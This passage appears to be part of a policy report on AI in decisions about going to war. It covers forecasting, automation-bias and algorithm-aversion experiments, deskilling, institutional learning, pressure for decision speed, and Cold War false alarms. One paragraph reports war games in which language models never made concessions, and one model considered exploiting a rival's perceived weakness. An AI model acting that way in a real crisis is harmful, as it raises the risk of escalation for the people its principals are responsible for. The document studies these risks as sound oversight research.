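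The Iraq war weakens the case for giving experts a veto over evidence. The experts who should have rejected the claims about weapons mostly endorsed them, so requiring their approval would have made false claims look stronger. An AI system reading the same reports would probably have made the same mistake, although a good one might have noticed how many of the reports came from one man. A veto could have helped with the claims that Iraq was linked to al-Qaeda, because the experts were right about those and the politicians did not want to listen.

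Even a correct estimate would not have settled whether to invade. France and Germany opposed the war although many people in both governments suspected that Iraq had some of these weapons. The two countries disagreed with the United States about how a government should respond.

### Predicting a war and judging whether it is worth fighting

Even with a prediction, a government still has to decide how much each outcome matters. Economists who write about AI often call this judgement. A simple calculation shows how much depends on that judgement.

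Suppose that a government cares only about saving lives and that striking first would certainly prevent an attack. Let *p* be the probability that the attack would otherwise come. Striking saves lives on average only if *p* is higher than the deaths from striking divided by the deaths from the attack. If a strike would kill 20,000 people and an attack would kill 50,000, the government should strike only if *p* is above 40 per cent.

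Now suppose that the government counts only its own citizens, and that 2,000 of them would die if it struck first and 20,000 if it were attacked. The threshold for striking falls to 10 per cent. Given a forecast of 25 per cent, this government would strike, while one that counted everyone would wait, even if both used the same perfectly calibrated AI system. The legal tests for going to war restrict the choice further, since a state cannot lawfully attack another just because it expects fewer deaths if it does.

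This seems to leave a role for experts, who could hand prediction over to machines and concentrate on judgement. But a democracy entrusts that judgement to elected leaders, so if AI makes the better predictions, experts may appear to have nothing left to do.

Experts still have several important tasks, however. Somebody has to choose the questions. De Neufville points out that decision-makers need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it less likely, so its probability alone does not help them much. A specialist may also know a fact that no database contains, such as a private promise between two ministers. An officer can explain what a "limited strike" would involve, so that a prime minister doesn't approve something much larger than the phrase suggests.

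These tasks support a narrower version of Davis's proposal. They require deep knowledge, but the expert doesn't have to forecast better than the machine. It is uncertain whether senior experts perform them well, because forecasting tournaments score the answers, not the choice of questions. AI may also become good at some of these tasks. A language model can already suggest ten alternative questions in a few seconds, although someone still has to recognise which one matters.

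### AI as an aid to human judgement

Besides competing with AI or checking it, experts could use it to improve their own advice. Karina Vold, a philosopher at the University of Toronto who took part in Erskine's project, looked for ways AI could make senior commanders better advisers on going to war. She does not recommend using it, since the risks may outweigh the benefits. She starts from the premise that commanders rely heavily on intuition, which lets an experienced person quickly see what is important in a complicated situation.

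Vold suggests that AI could rank possible courses of action so that a commander with little time can concentrate on a few. It could also draw diagrams to help the commander picture how events might develop, and monitor signs of exhaustion through a smart watch or similar device. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the president's advisers made major decisions on very little sleep.

Her first two suggestions depend on the commander's intuition being good. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about intuition, concluded in 2009 that people can develop reliable intuition only where events follow regular patterns and they get clear feedback, as in chess. Hardly anyone has enough experience of starting wars to develop it there, which may be one reason Tetlock's experts did so poorly. Shortening the list of options is risky too, because a tool that did so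 on the first day of the Cuban missile crisis might have removed the blockade that Kennedy eventually chose.

Monitoring tiredness seems safer, since no one has to predict what an adversary will do. The commander would have to agree to it, and the government would have to protect the data, because a foreign intelligence service would want to know when a rival's top general had not slept.

Wheeler and Holmes argue in Erskine's report that AI could strengthen security dilemma sensibility, the awareness that an adversary may be acting out of fear, by searching historical and current data for patterns that analysts might miss. One of their thought experiments concerns Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that some Soviet officials may have taken for preparation for a nuclear attack. A system that connected Soviet alerts with the timing of the exercise could have prompted Western leaders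 to ask whether they were causing the alarm.

Payne's games suggest that such insight may not be enough. His models produced long and often sophisticated analyses of what their opponents believed and feared, but never made a concession. One model noted that its rival might see a signal as weakness, which it could then exploit. An aggressive leader could use an AI system's account of an adversary's fears in the same way. Wheeler and Holmes do not expect AI to create trust by itself. They warn that relying on it too much could make diplomacy impersonal, when leaders often need to meet to believe each other.

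*AI forecasting in 2026* describes a study in which 991 people made forecasts, and those with an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than the others. Today's systems are much better, so they could probably help people more. But they can also match top forecasters without human help, so a government would need to know whether its experts still improved the result or now made it worse.

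It could find out by asking experts to write down their own estimate before they see the machine's, and a revised one afterwards. Officials could then score the expert, the machine and the revised estimate on hundreds of questions during peacetime, when mistakes do less harm. That would give Davis's proposed assessments something definite to measure. The scores would also show which experts improved on the machine's forecast and which ones copied it.

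## Whether experts defer to the machine

An expert who approves whatever the machine recommends delays a decision about war without adding any judgement. Even someone with thirty years' experience could end up doing this. The software behind an 82 per cent warning may have processed thousands of sources that nobody in the room has seen, and only an expert who disagrees with it has to give reasons.

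Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it enough. Psychologists have studied it mostly in pilots and doctors. Political scientists have recently begun to test soldiers and officers for it, and have found less than critics of military AI expected.

### Failing to look and overriding the evidence

Automation bias occurs when a person follows a computer's output despite available evidence against it, because they either don't check that evidence or check it and discount it. The output may be an alarm or the absence of one. If no contrary evidence was available, following a wrong output is just an ordinary mistake.

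*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people do not check the computer's output, from strong automation bias, in which they check it but follow it anyway. Either can lead to an error of commission (acting on a wrong output) or an error of omission (doing nothing because no alert came).

| | The expert does not look | The expert looks but follows the computer |
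|---|---|---|
| The system wrongly warns of an attack (commission) | An admiral accepts a warning about ships loading without asking where the marines are | The admiral learns that the marines are in barracks, but assumes the software has found something more important |
| The system misses a real attack (omission) | An analyst sees no alert and leaves a report about cancelled army leave unread | The analyst reads the report and worries, but drops the matter because the screen still shows a low risk |

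People who fail to check the computer's output are mostly saving effort, since another check seems pointless after a hundred correct outputs. People who follow the computer despite contrary evidence trust it too much, often because of its reputation or past successes. Jovchevski and colleagues regard failing to check as negligence. They find following the computer despite contrary evidence more troubling, because the person has seen a reason for doubt and still gives up a judgement they had a duty to make.

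Requiring generals to open the original intelligence would help with the negligence, but it wouldn't help when a general reads the intelligence, sees that it contradicts the machine's output and still believes the output.

Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 study in which Kathleen Mosier and others gave pilots a simulated engine fire. Three-quarters followed an automated checklist's instruction to shut down the wrong engine, despite contrary signs in the cockpit. Only a quarter made that mistake with a traditional checklist. In Iraq in 2003, American crews operating Patriot missiles accepted the system's classification of friendly aircraft as threats, although they had noticed errors in some of its displays. The missiles hit a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

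People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, of rejecting a computer's advice when it is right. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress. Whether an expert rejects the wrong outputs and accepts the right ones is therefore a better test of the expert than how often they say no.

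Sometimes experts defer to a machine only because they lack the time to check it. Critics have blamed automation bias for deaths in Gaza, where Israeli analysts reportedly approved targets from an AI system called Lavender after checking them for a few seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong about how long the checks took. If the analysts really had no time to check, Jovchevski and colleagues argue, this was misuse of the system and not automation bias. In that case, training the analysts about automation bias would not have fixed the lack of time.

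### Testing deference with pictures of aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants looked at an aircraft's wings and tail and decided whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each. After each answer, they usually received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The recommendation could be right or wrong, and they could change their answer.

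People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with a recommendation. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. When the advice came from an algorithm, people with the least background switched about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent for people with a moderate background, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. This pattern resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

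The result raises a doubt about Davis's recommendation that senior experts receive basic technical training. A general who goes from knowing nothing about AI to knowing a little might defer to it more. The experiment cannot show that training has this effect, because it compared different people at a single time. It also included few people who knew much about AI, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. Still, governments should test officers after such a course rather than assume it worked.

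A person who corrects a mistake after good advice has used the system well, so not every switch is automation bias. People who got every practice round right switched 18 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. If decisions about war are similar, experts who know the adversary well might be less likely to defer to the machine.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds and the public in 9.0 per cent. These percentages are out of all the easier rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance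 of following it was 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and AI background.

The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in training. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human hardly mattered. An expert reviewing a warning ought likewise to rely on a system only as far as its testing justifies.

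Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. That figure is probably too high. The cadets did about 1,180 easier rounds in total, and an AI gave advice in roughly four-ninths of these, or about 524. The analysis covers 516 rounds, so it seems to include some where a cadet's first answer already matched the advice, and keeping that answer isn't a rejection.

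The comparison between the groups has weaknesses too. The public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. The cadets were also better at the task from the start, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right against the public's 52 per cent. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they could not tell whether military training, lessons about AI or the kind of person who goes to West Point explained the difference between the groups.

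### What senior officers say they trust

Cadets in their early twenties are much less senior than the high-level experts Davis has in mind. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers closer to that level, at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The United States chooses its generals and admirals from such officers. Most of those surveyed were between 36 and 55.

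Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, the method Chupilkin applied to language models. Each officer read nine scenarios about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against a powerful adversary. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the scenarios and asked the officers how much they trusted the AI. The table gives some of the effects on trust, measured from 0 (strong distrust) to 100 (strong trust).

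| Change in the scenario | Effect on trust, in points |
|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian casualties, instead of the lowest | −31 |
| Maximum precision, instead of moderate | +11 |
| International regulation, instead of none | +9 |
| Full autonomy, instead of some human control | −9 |
| Use for collecting intelligence, instead of strikes | +7 |
| High contribution to the mission, instead of medium | +5 |

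It made no clear difference whether adversaries such as China and Russia also used the technology. The officers' comments were cautious. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

Lushenko argues that his findings contradict scholars who think soldiers defer uncritically to machines. But his survey gave respondents no AI advice to follow or reject. An officer might honestly report distrust and still accept a machine's warning when tired and afraid of being the person who ignored it. Lushenko also applies the results to strategic decisions, although the scenarios describe technology used in a war that has already begun.

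The survey is more useful as a guide to what would make officers trust a system. Some of those factors, such as international regulation, have little to do with whether a particular output is right.

### Soldiers who rejected the machine's advice

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an Israeli study in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, examined decisions instead of attitudes. In two experiments, 2,015 military personnel used a realistic replica of an AI targeting system. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the system's recommendations reduced this aversion and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

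In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes an experiment conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, which is probably the same research. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, but this gap disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this was a single study with clear limitations.

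Members of the public have behaved differently. In 2024 Colin Holbrook and colleagues found that people in simulated drone missions often reversed their decisions about whether to kill when an AI's advice contradicted them, even though the advice was random. Other people may ignore AI advice entirely. A paper from the Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments that researchers in Canberra ran in 2024 on choices about whether to shoot, with and without AI labels on the screen. An article from the Centre about experiments with decision aids questions the common assumption that military personnel will consider the output of such tools.

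The Israeli results may not carry over to decisions about starting a war. A soldier who doubts a target the machine has picked can usually refuse to strike, and that is the cautious choice for the soldier. But a government that receives a warning of surprise attack may think it more dangerous to do nothing, so caution could lead a minister to believe the machine.

### Partial protection from expertise

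Experience seems to help people resist wrong advice, but even very experienced specialists can be misled. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

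Experience may even make errors of omission more likely. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to them than inexperienced ones. A reliable system can have a similar effect. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A warning system that has long been right that no attack was coming could therefore leave its users badly prepared when it misses one.

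There is less evidence about time pressure. In the harder rounds of Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers after AI advice. But difficulty depended on both the time limit and how much of the aircraft they could see, so the effect of time alone is unclear. In Erskine's report, Renic suggests using virtual reality to speed up and slow down simulated decisions about war, to find the point at which people stop exercising real control. Such a test would be especially valuable with senior experts, because these experiments mainly involved civilians, cadets and soldiers choosing targets.

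Experts can also defer without noticing if AI has already filtered the options they see. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes this danger for commanders. An experiment in which people accept or reject one recommendation would not detect this kind of deference.

### Where the next experts come from

In the invented crisis over the island, an intelligence specialist knew to ask where the rival's marines were because she had followed its navy for years. People acquire such knowledge partly through dull work, such as counting ships, comparing photographs and summarising reports. AI can now do much of this work. An agency that automates it will save money immediately, but in fifteen years it may have nobody who knows what normal activity in that port looks like.

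Deskilling, the loss of human skill when a machine does the work, can affect people who are already experts. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors in Poland, before and after their clinics introduced AI to help find growths. The share of examinations without AI in which the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28 per cent to 22 per cent. The study did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so other changes between the two periods may explain part of the fall.

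A similar decline among intelligence analysts would be harder to notice, because they see far fewer crises than doctors see patients. Vold warns in Erskine's report that AI systems that assist thinking can cause "moral and cognitive atrophy", and that users may be badly affected if the systems change or stop working. An adversary planning an attack would have good reason to disable them first.

The continued training that Davis wants for senior experts may maintain their skills, but their successors need a way to acquire them. Trainees could write their own assessment of the day's images before seeing the AI's version, though the agency would then be paying for the same work twice. With AI's help, they could also work through a hundred historical crises in a year and learn immediately how each one ended, which is far more feedback than an ordinary career provides. Real crises would still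 differ from the exercises, so the routine work would remain important.

### Four obstacles to learning from mistakes

Organisations can lose abilities too. Erskine and Davis argue that a state learns when it examines its past decisions and then changes its rules and procedures. Their example is Britain, where the official inquiry concluded in 2016 that the government had gone to war in Iraq before exhausting peaceful options. Departments then reviewed how they shared information and challenged advice. Erskine and Davis expect AI to create four obstacles to this kind of learning.

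Erskine and Davis call one of these *disrupted deliberative structures*. New software changes who talks to whom, and a government may lose its habits of review as a result. For example, warnings might start to go straight from the system to a screen in the prime minister's office, instead of through the weekly meeting where analysts discussed their mistakes. After a few months, somebody might cancel the meeting. Erskine and Davis accept that governments may rebuild such processes in time.

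*Obscured decision-making processes* make it harder to find out afterwards what went wrong. Investigators could trace the claims about Iraq's mobile weapons laboratories largely to one defector. If a war began with an 82 per cent warning from software, investigators might know the figure, the date and the software's name but still be unable to explain why the estimate was not 40 per cent.

Deference can also become part of an organisation's procedures and culture, which Erskine and Davis call *institutional automation bias*. For example, a ministry might require written reasons only from people who reject the system's assessment. Individual deference can also build up across offices. If three reviewers judge independently and each has a 20 per cent chance of approving a false alarm, all three will approve it 0.8 per cent of the time. If two of them simply trust the first reviewer, this rises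 to 20 per cent.

The remaining obstacle is *magnified institutional conservatism*. Organisations already resist change, and software trained on past data may strengthen that resistance. For example, a government might regret an intervention and resolve to try mediation earlier next time. If its system was trained on thirty years of planning papers, the system may still rank a quick intervention near the top.

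Erskine and Davis fear that these obstacles would together cause "institutional atrophy" and make a state less responsive when others accuse it of breaking the rules on going to war. They want other researchers to test these predictions. They have not measured any of the four obstacles in a government.

AI could make some decisions easier to investigate. Software can keep a complete record of its inputs and outputs. Investigators could also rerun it without one suspicious report to see whether the warning disappears, which they cannot do with a minister's judgment. The rerun would work only if the department had kept the exact version of the model and its data. The prediction about conservatism seems weaker for systems that search current news than for those that rely only on old records.

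Institutional automation bias seems the most likely of the four, because busy offices tend to drop checks that rarely find anything. A government could also measure it fairly easily by recording how long reviewers spend on each warning and seeing whether the time shrinks over the years.

### Ways to reduce deference

The most popular remedy is AI literacy, meaning enough understanding of AI to use it well. Davis recommends it for senior experts, Lushenko for Australian officers and Heng for analysts and policymakers. The West Point results are encouraging, but Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a little knowledge of AI could make matters worse.

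The content of training probably matters. In 2000 Linda Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that training people specifically about automation bias made them less likely to follow a computer's wrong instructions, but did not help them notice problems when the computer gave no alert. In the same experiment, pairs made these errors as often as people working alone. A second signature on a warning may therefore add little protection unless the second person checks the evidence separately.

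Explanations can help people use a system, as they did in the Israeli experiments, but making people more willing to accept its output is an improvement only if the system is right. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI.

There is better evidence for having experts form their own view before they see the AI's output. Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the software forced them to think, for instance by asking for their own answer first, but participants liked the most effective versions least. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who recorded an answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

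Participants in the aircraft experiments also answered before they saw any advice. Analysts could defer more in an office where the machine's figure is the first thing they see each morning. Experts who already write down an estimate before opening the system's assessment, so that officials can score them, could also list a few possible responses, which would make it easier to notice when the software had left out a good option. This might take someone who follows the region every day only a few minutes.

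Jovchevski and colleagues propose building some of this into the software through "epistemic friction", design features that make users stop and reflect before they accept an output. Their argument is philosophical. They expect these features to reduce automation bias but have not measured the effect.

Making people accountable for accuracy has had mixed results. In another experiment, published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. In the 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues told professional pilots that they would be accountable, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt responsible checked more often and made fewer errors, which suggests that a sense of responsibility may be hard to impose.

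Experts who assess warnings of war are especially hard to hold accountable. An expert who dismisses a warning before a real attack may be blamed for life, but if an expert endorses a false warning and the government then strikes first, the mistake may never be discovered. Judging experts by results alone would therefore encourage them to agree with alarms. It would be fairer to judge them on whether they examined the original intelligence and reported their doubts.

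To train people to question assumptions, Heng suggests role-playing games in which officials act as Chinese and American leaders, and short stories about the dangers of trusting AI too much. He also cites a proposal from the Alan Turing Institute for optional expert briefings just before important security meetings that rely on AI-assisted intelligence. Armed forces already use games and fiction in training, but Heng has no experimental evidence that they reduce automation bias. He warns that analysts may become overconfident or complacent after a course.

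A government could test its training by planting false outputs in exercises. Airports test luggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. A warning exercise could include both false reassurances and false alarms, and officials could compare how many each expert caught before and after a course. They would have to keep the exercise data separate from the real system. In November 1979, a training scenario got into the live computers of the North American air defence command, and for several minutes the scenario looked like a Soviet missile attack.

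## The argument that experts are too slow

The officers on duty in November 1979 had only minutes to discover that the Soviet attack on their screens was a training scenario. No cabinet could have met in that time, let alone questioned a panel of specialists. Experts who need an hour to give advice can't help in a crisis that lasts ten minutes, and an enemy who knows about the delay may plan to exploit it.

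### Deciding before the enemy does

The argument treats war as a race between two decision cycles. Each side watches the other, works out what is happening, chooses a response and carries it out. If one side completes the cycle in ten minutes and the other needs an hour, the slower side's decisions, however wise, respond to a situation that no longer exists. AI shortens the cycle for whoever uses it, so a state that makes its software wait for experts gives the enemy a lead. That lead could be decisive at the start of a war, because the first attack may destroy the state's forces before the experts finish their discussion.

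In the Six-Day War, for example, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground within a few hours on the morning of 5 June 1967, and Egypt never regained control of the air. Egypt's most senior commander was flying to visit troops that morning, and the air defences had orders to hold their fire to avoid shooting him down.

But the Israeli government had spent three weeks deciding whether to attack. In late May the cabinet split evenly and chose to wait. The attack was quick because the pilots had practised it for years. A state that is thinking of starting a war can decide slowly and still fight quickly, so the argument about speed mainly concerns states that have to respond to someone else.

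### Boyd's loop

John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became a military theorist, gave this idea its best-known form. He divided a decision into four steps (observe, orient, decide and act), known as the OODA loop. A pilot sees an enemy aircraft, works out what it is doing, picks a manoeuvre and flies it. The manoeuvre changes the situation, so the pilot has to observe again. In the popular version of the theory, the pilot who goes round the loop faster wins.

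A government in a crisis goes through the same steps. Satellites observe ships loading, analysts and officials orient themselves by judging what the loading means, the prime minister decides, and the navy acts. Software can already make the observing much faster.

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that the popular version of Boyd's loop leaves out most of what he meant. Boyd came to think that orientation was the most important step. It draws on culture, past experience and new information, and it affects both what people notice and what they decide. If a government has misunderstood its rival, going round the loop faster will therefore make it act on the mistake sooner without correcting it.

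Johnson also borrows the idea of tight coupling from Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents. In a tightly coupled system, each step sets off the next so quickly that nobody can intervene. A university is loosely coupled, because people have time to rearrange things when something goes wrong. Perrow worried most about systems that are both tightly coupled and complex, because their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and the failure spreads before anyone understands it. A warning system that triggered a military response by itself would be both, and putting an expert between the warning and the response would loosen the coupling.

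In a summary of his argument for CSIS, Johnson calls efforts to shorten the cycle "rapid looping". He thinks automation works best when the information is good and the judgement fairly predictable. Neither condition holds in a nuclear crisis, and software would have to learn from simulations because there is so little real data. A false alarm could then start an escalation that neither side wanted.

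Johnson's claim that AI could not reliably help people make the predictions behind strategic decisions has aged badly. By 2026, AI systems were matching the best human forecasters on ordinary geopolitical questions. His point about orientation has held up better, since those systems answer questions that somebody else has already framed.

Johnson describes other critics who doubt that a theory of air combat has much to offer a government managing a nuclear crisis. They have a good case. A pilot wants to shoot the opponent down before the opponent can react, but a government in a crisis often wants its opponent to reconsider, which takes time. The blockade of Cuba gave Khrushchev several days to turn his ships around, and a faster American decision cycle would have taken those days away.

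### Speed as official policy

Governments have nevertheless made speed a goal. In May 2025 the British defence ministry announced more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web", which would connect sensors and weapons so that the armed forces could make and carry out battlefield decisions faster.

American officials have gone further. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, signed an AI strategy for the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The strategy (Department of War 2026) describes military AI as a race and concludes that "speed wins". Hegseth told staff to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying, "Speed wins; speed dominates." ExecutiveGov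 quotes Emil Michael, his under secretary for research, as saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era".

These officials were talking about how fast the department adopts AI, and none of them said that a president should decide on war more quickly. Still, the strategy would affect what a president sees. It calls for AI agents that help with decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and for the newest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. It lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers", and a board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law.

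An expert who has ten minutes to judge a warning depends on tests done months earlier. If the model behind the warning is three weeks old, there may be hardly any tests. The cadets at West Point relied more on a system when they heard it had been tested extensively. That is sensible, but the information is less useful if the department rushed the tests. Faster adoption could therefore make decisions slower, because experts would have to do more of the checking during the crisis.

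The strategy also requires monthly reports on "operational cycle-time" for its main projects. Officials tend to improve whatever their superiors measure, and none of the required metrics tracks how often a pause prevented a mistake.

### When checking weakens deterrence

Osoba wants a minimum standard for governing military AI, but he also makes one of the better arguments against too much governance. In his contribution to Erskine's report, he describes a hypothetical scenario in which inefficient AI governance slows a state's decisions and so undermines deterrence.

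Suppose a rival needs six hours to seize an island, and the defenders' reinforcements need four hours to get there. If the government decides within one hour, the reinforcements arrive after five hours, in time to stop the landing. If its rules on AI add two hours of approvals, the reinforcements arrive after seven hours, which is too late. A rival that knows about this delay has a reason to attack, even if the government's experts would eventually have made the right decision.

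This objection is serious because the delay does harm before any crisis begins. But it applies only if a few hours could decide whether the rival takes the island. If the rival needed two days, two extra hours of approvals would make no difference. The defender might also be able to punish the rival afterwards, by sinking its ships or cutting off its trade, and that punishment can deter almost as well if it comes two days later. This is less reassuring for the people on the island, since retaking it would probably kill more people than holding it.

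Osoba criticizes inefficient governance and recommends balancing accountability with efficiency. Most approvals can happen in peacetime, when they delay nobody. He has not measured how much delay would tempt a rival, which would be hard to do.

Speed can weaken deterrence too. A threat restrains a rival only if the rival expects to be safe when it holds back. If the rival believes a nervous government might bomb its ports because of a software error, holding back no longer protects it, and it may decide to strike first.

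### How long does a government have?

The hardest case is a nuclear missile in flight. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) puts the usual time from launch to impact at less than 30 minutes. A president who wants to fire land-based missiles before the attack destroys them has to decide and launch within that time.

The table gives rough times for the United States. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command for decades, estimated that officers at the warning centre had about three minutes for a first assessment, and that missiles could leave their silos about five minutes after the president's decision. The times for radar confirmation and for briefing the president are assumptions, as is the 12-minute flight time for a missile launched from a submarine near the coast.

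| Step | Missile from Russia, minutes | Missile from a nearby submarine, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 12 |
| Satellites detect the launch | −1 | −1 |
| Officers assess the warning, and for the Russian missile wait until radar can see it | −9 | −3 |
| Officials reach the president and explain the options | −3 | −3 |
| Crews receive the order and launch | −5 | −5 |
| Left for the decision | 12 | 0 |

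Real presidents might have less time. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have six minutes. In either case, a specialist already on the line could answer one or two questions, but there would be no time for a meeting. If the missile came from a nearby submarine, there would be no time even for the questions.

Most wars are not like this. The next table shows how long some governments took to use force after the event that made them consider it.

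| Event | First use of force in response | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian troops move into Sinai, May 1967 | Israel attacks Egypt | 22 days |
| Argentina seizes the Falkland Islands, April 1982 | British forces retake South Georgia | 23 days |
| Iraq invades Kuwait, August 1990 | An American-led coalition bombs Iraq | 168 days |
| Al-Qaeda attacks the United States, September 2001 | American and British forces bomb Afghanistan | 26 days |

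There was time to consult experts in all of these cases. Two hours of questions from them would have used less than half a per cent of the time available, and they could have worked during the time it took for ships to sail, allies to agree and troops to train.

Some decisions fall in between. Early on 6 October 1973, Israel learned from an agent that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. Prime Minister Golda Meir met her advisers at about eight in the morning. The military chief of staff, David Elazar, wanted to bomb Syria first. Defence Minister Moshe Dayan disagreed, and Meir refused because she thought the United States might not help Israel if it seemed to have started the war. Egypt and Syria attacked at about two in the afternoon. Israel suffered heavy losses in the first days and later received American weapons.

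Six hours was enough for an expert to make his case and for an elected leader to overrule him. It was enough because they were all nearby and already knew the subject. Waiting also had a real downside, because the warning was true.

The objection holds for decisions that a government must make in minutes, but not for those it can make over weeks. When a government has hours, whether the objection holds depends on preparation. AI could make very short crises more common, for example if software responds automatically to a cyber attack, but it does not shorten the weeks a navy needs to cross an ocean.

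Governments can also create the shortage of time. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish an inherent scarcity of time, as when a missile is in flight, from an induced one, in which superiors push people to keep up with the software. If a decision-support system updates its ranking of options every ten minutes, a minister may feel behind after every discussion, even though the rival is still loading its ships. An expert could help a lot by asking what would happen if the government waited until morning.

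### What an alarm is worth

Acting at once is worthwhile only if the alarm is likely enough to be real. A calculation with invented figures shows how hard this condition is to meet.

Suppose that an excellent warning system examines 100,000 suspicious events, one of which is a real attack. The system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of other cases. On average, it will produce 0.99 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so about 1 per cent of its alarms will be real.

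Now let *W* be the extra loss from waiting if the attack is real, and *F* the loss from striking if the alarm is false. Striking at once is better on average only if

0.0098 × *W* > 0.9902 × *F*,

which means that *W* must be about 101 times as large as *F*. If striking a country that had not attacked would start a war that killed 20,000 people, waiting would have to cost about two million lives to justify an immediate strike.

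*W* includes only the part of an attack's harm that a government could have prevented by striking at once. A nuclear launch cannot stop warheads that are already on their way, so it mainly saves the launching state's own missiles. *F* is the harm from a nuclear war that nobody had started. It is hard to see how *W* could be as large as *F*, let alone 100 times larger.

A few minutes of checking can greatly change the odds that an attack is real. If a second sensor is just as accurate, makes its mistakes independently and also reports an attack, the chance rises from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent. The condition for striking is then far easier to meet, because *W* has to be only about a tenth of *F*. The nine minutes spent waiting for radar are therefore the most valuable in the budget.

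The starting assumption about how likely an attack is matters just as much. If one suspicious event in 100 were a real attack, as might be true at the height of a crisis, a single alarm from the same system would be right about 91 per cent of the time. The alarm looks the same on the screen in quiet periods and in crises, so someone has to judge how likely war is at that moment. A person who has followed the adversary for years can give that judgement in one sentence, and this may be the most useful thing an expert could do in twelve minutes. But a frightened expert could also make a false alarm look convincing.

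The law gives another reason to check. Ashley Deeks argues in Erskine's report that a state which attacks because of an AI error has probably broken international law, unless its mistake was honest and objectively reasonable. A government that had time to consult a second sensor but didn't would find it hard to show that its mistake met that standard.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

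Three Cold War cases allow a rough test of this argument. On 9 November 1979, a training scenario set off a missile alarm. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, and none of the stations had detected any missiles. The alert ended after about six minutes.

On 3 June 1980 screens at American command centres showed two missiles launched from submarines, then 220, and the numbers kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines. The officers noticed that the numbers differed between command centres and that the sensors showed no missiles. The same thing happened three days later, and engineers traced the false alarms to a faulty 46-cent computer chip. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that during one of the alarms of this period the national security adviser,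 Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about a minute from telephoning the president when he learned that it was false.

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Relations were very bad, since Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and unreliable, but he said afterwards that he had thought the odds were about even. Radar later showed no missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for launches.

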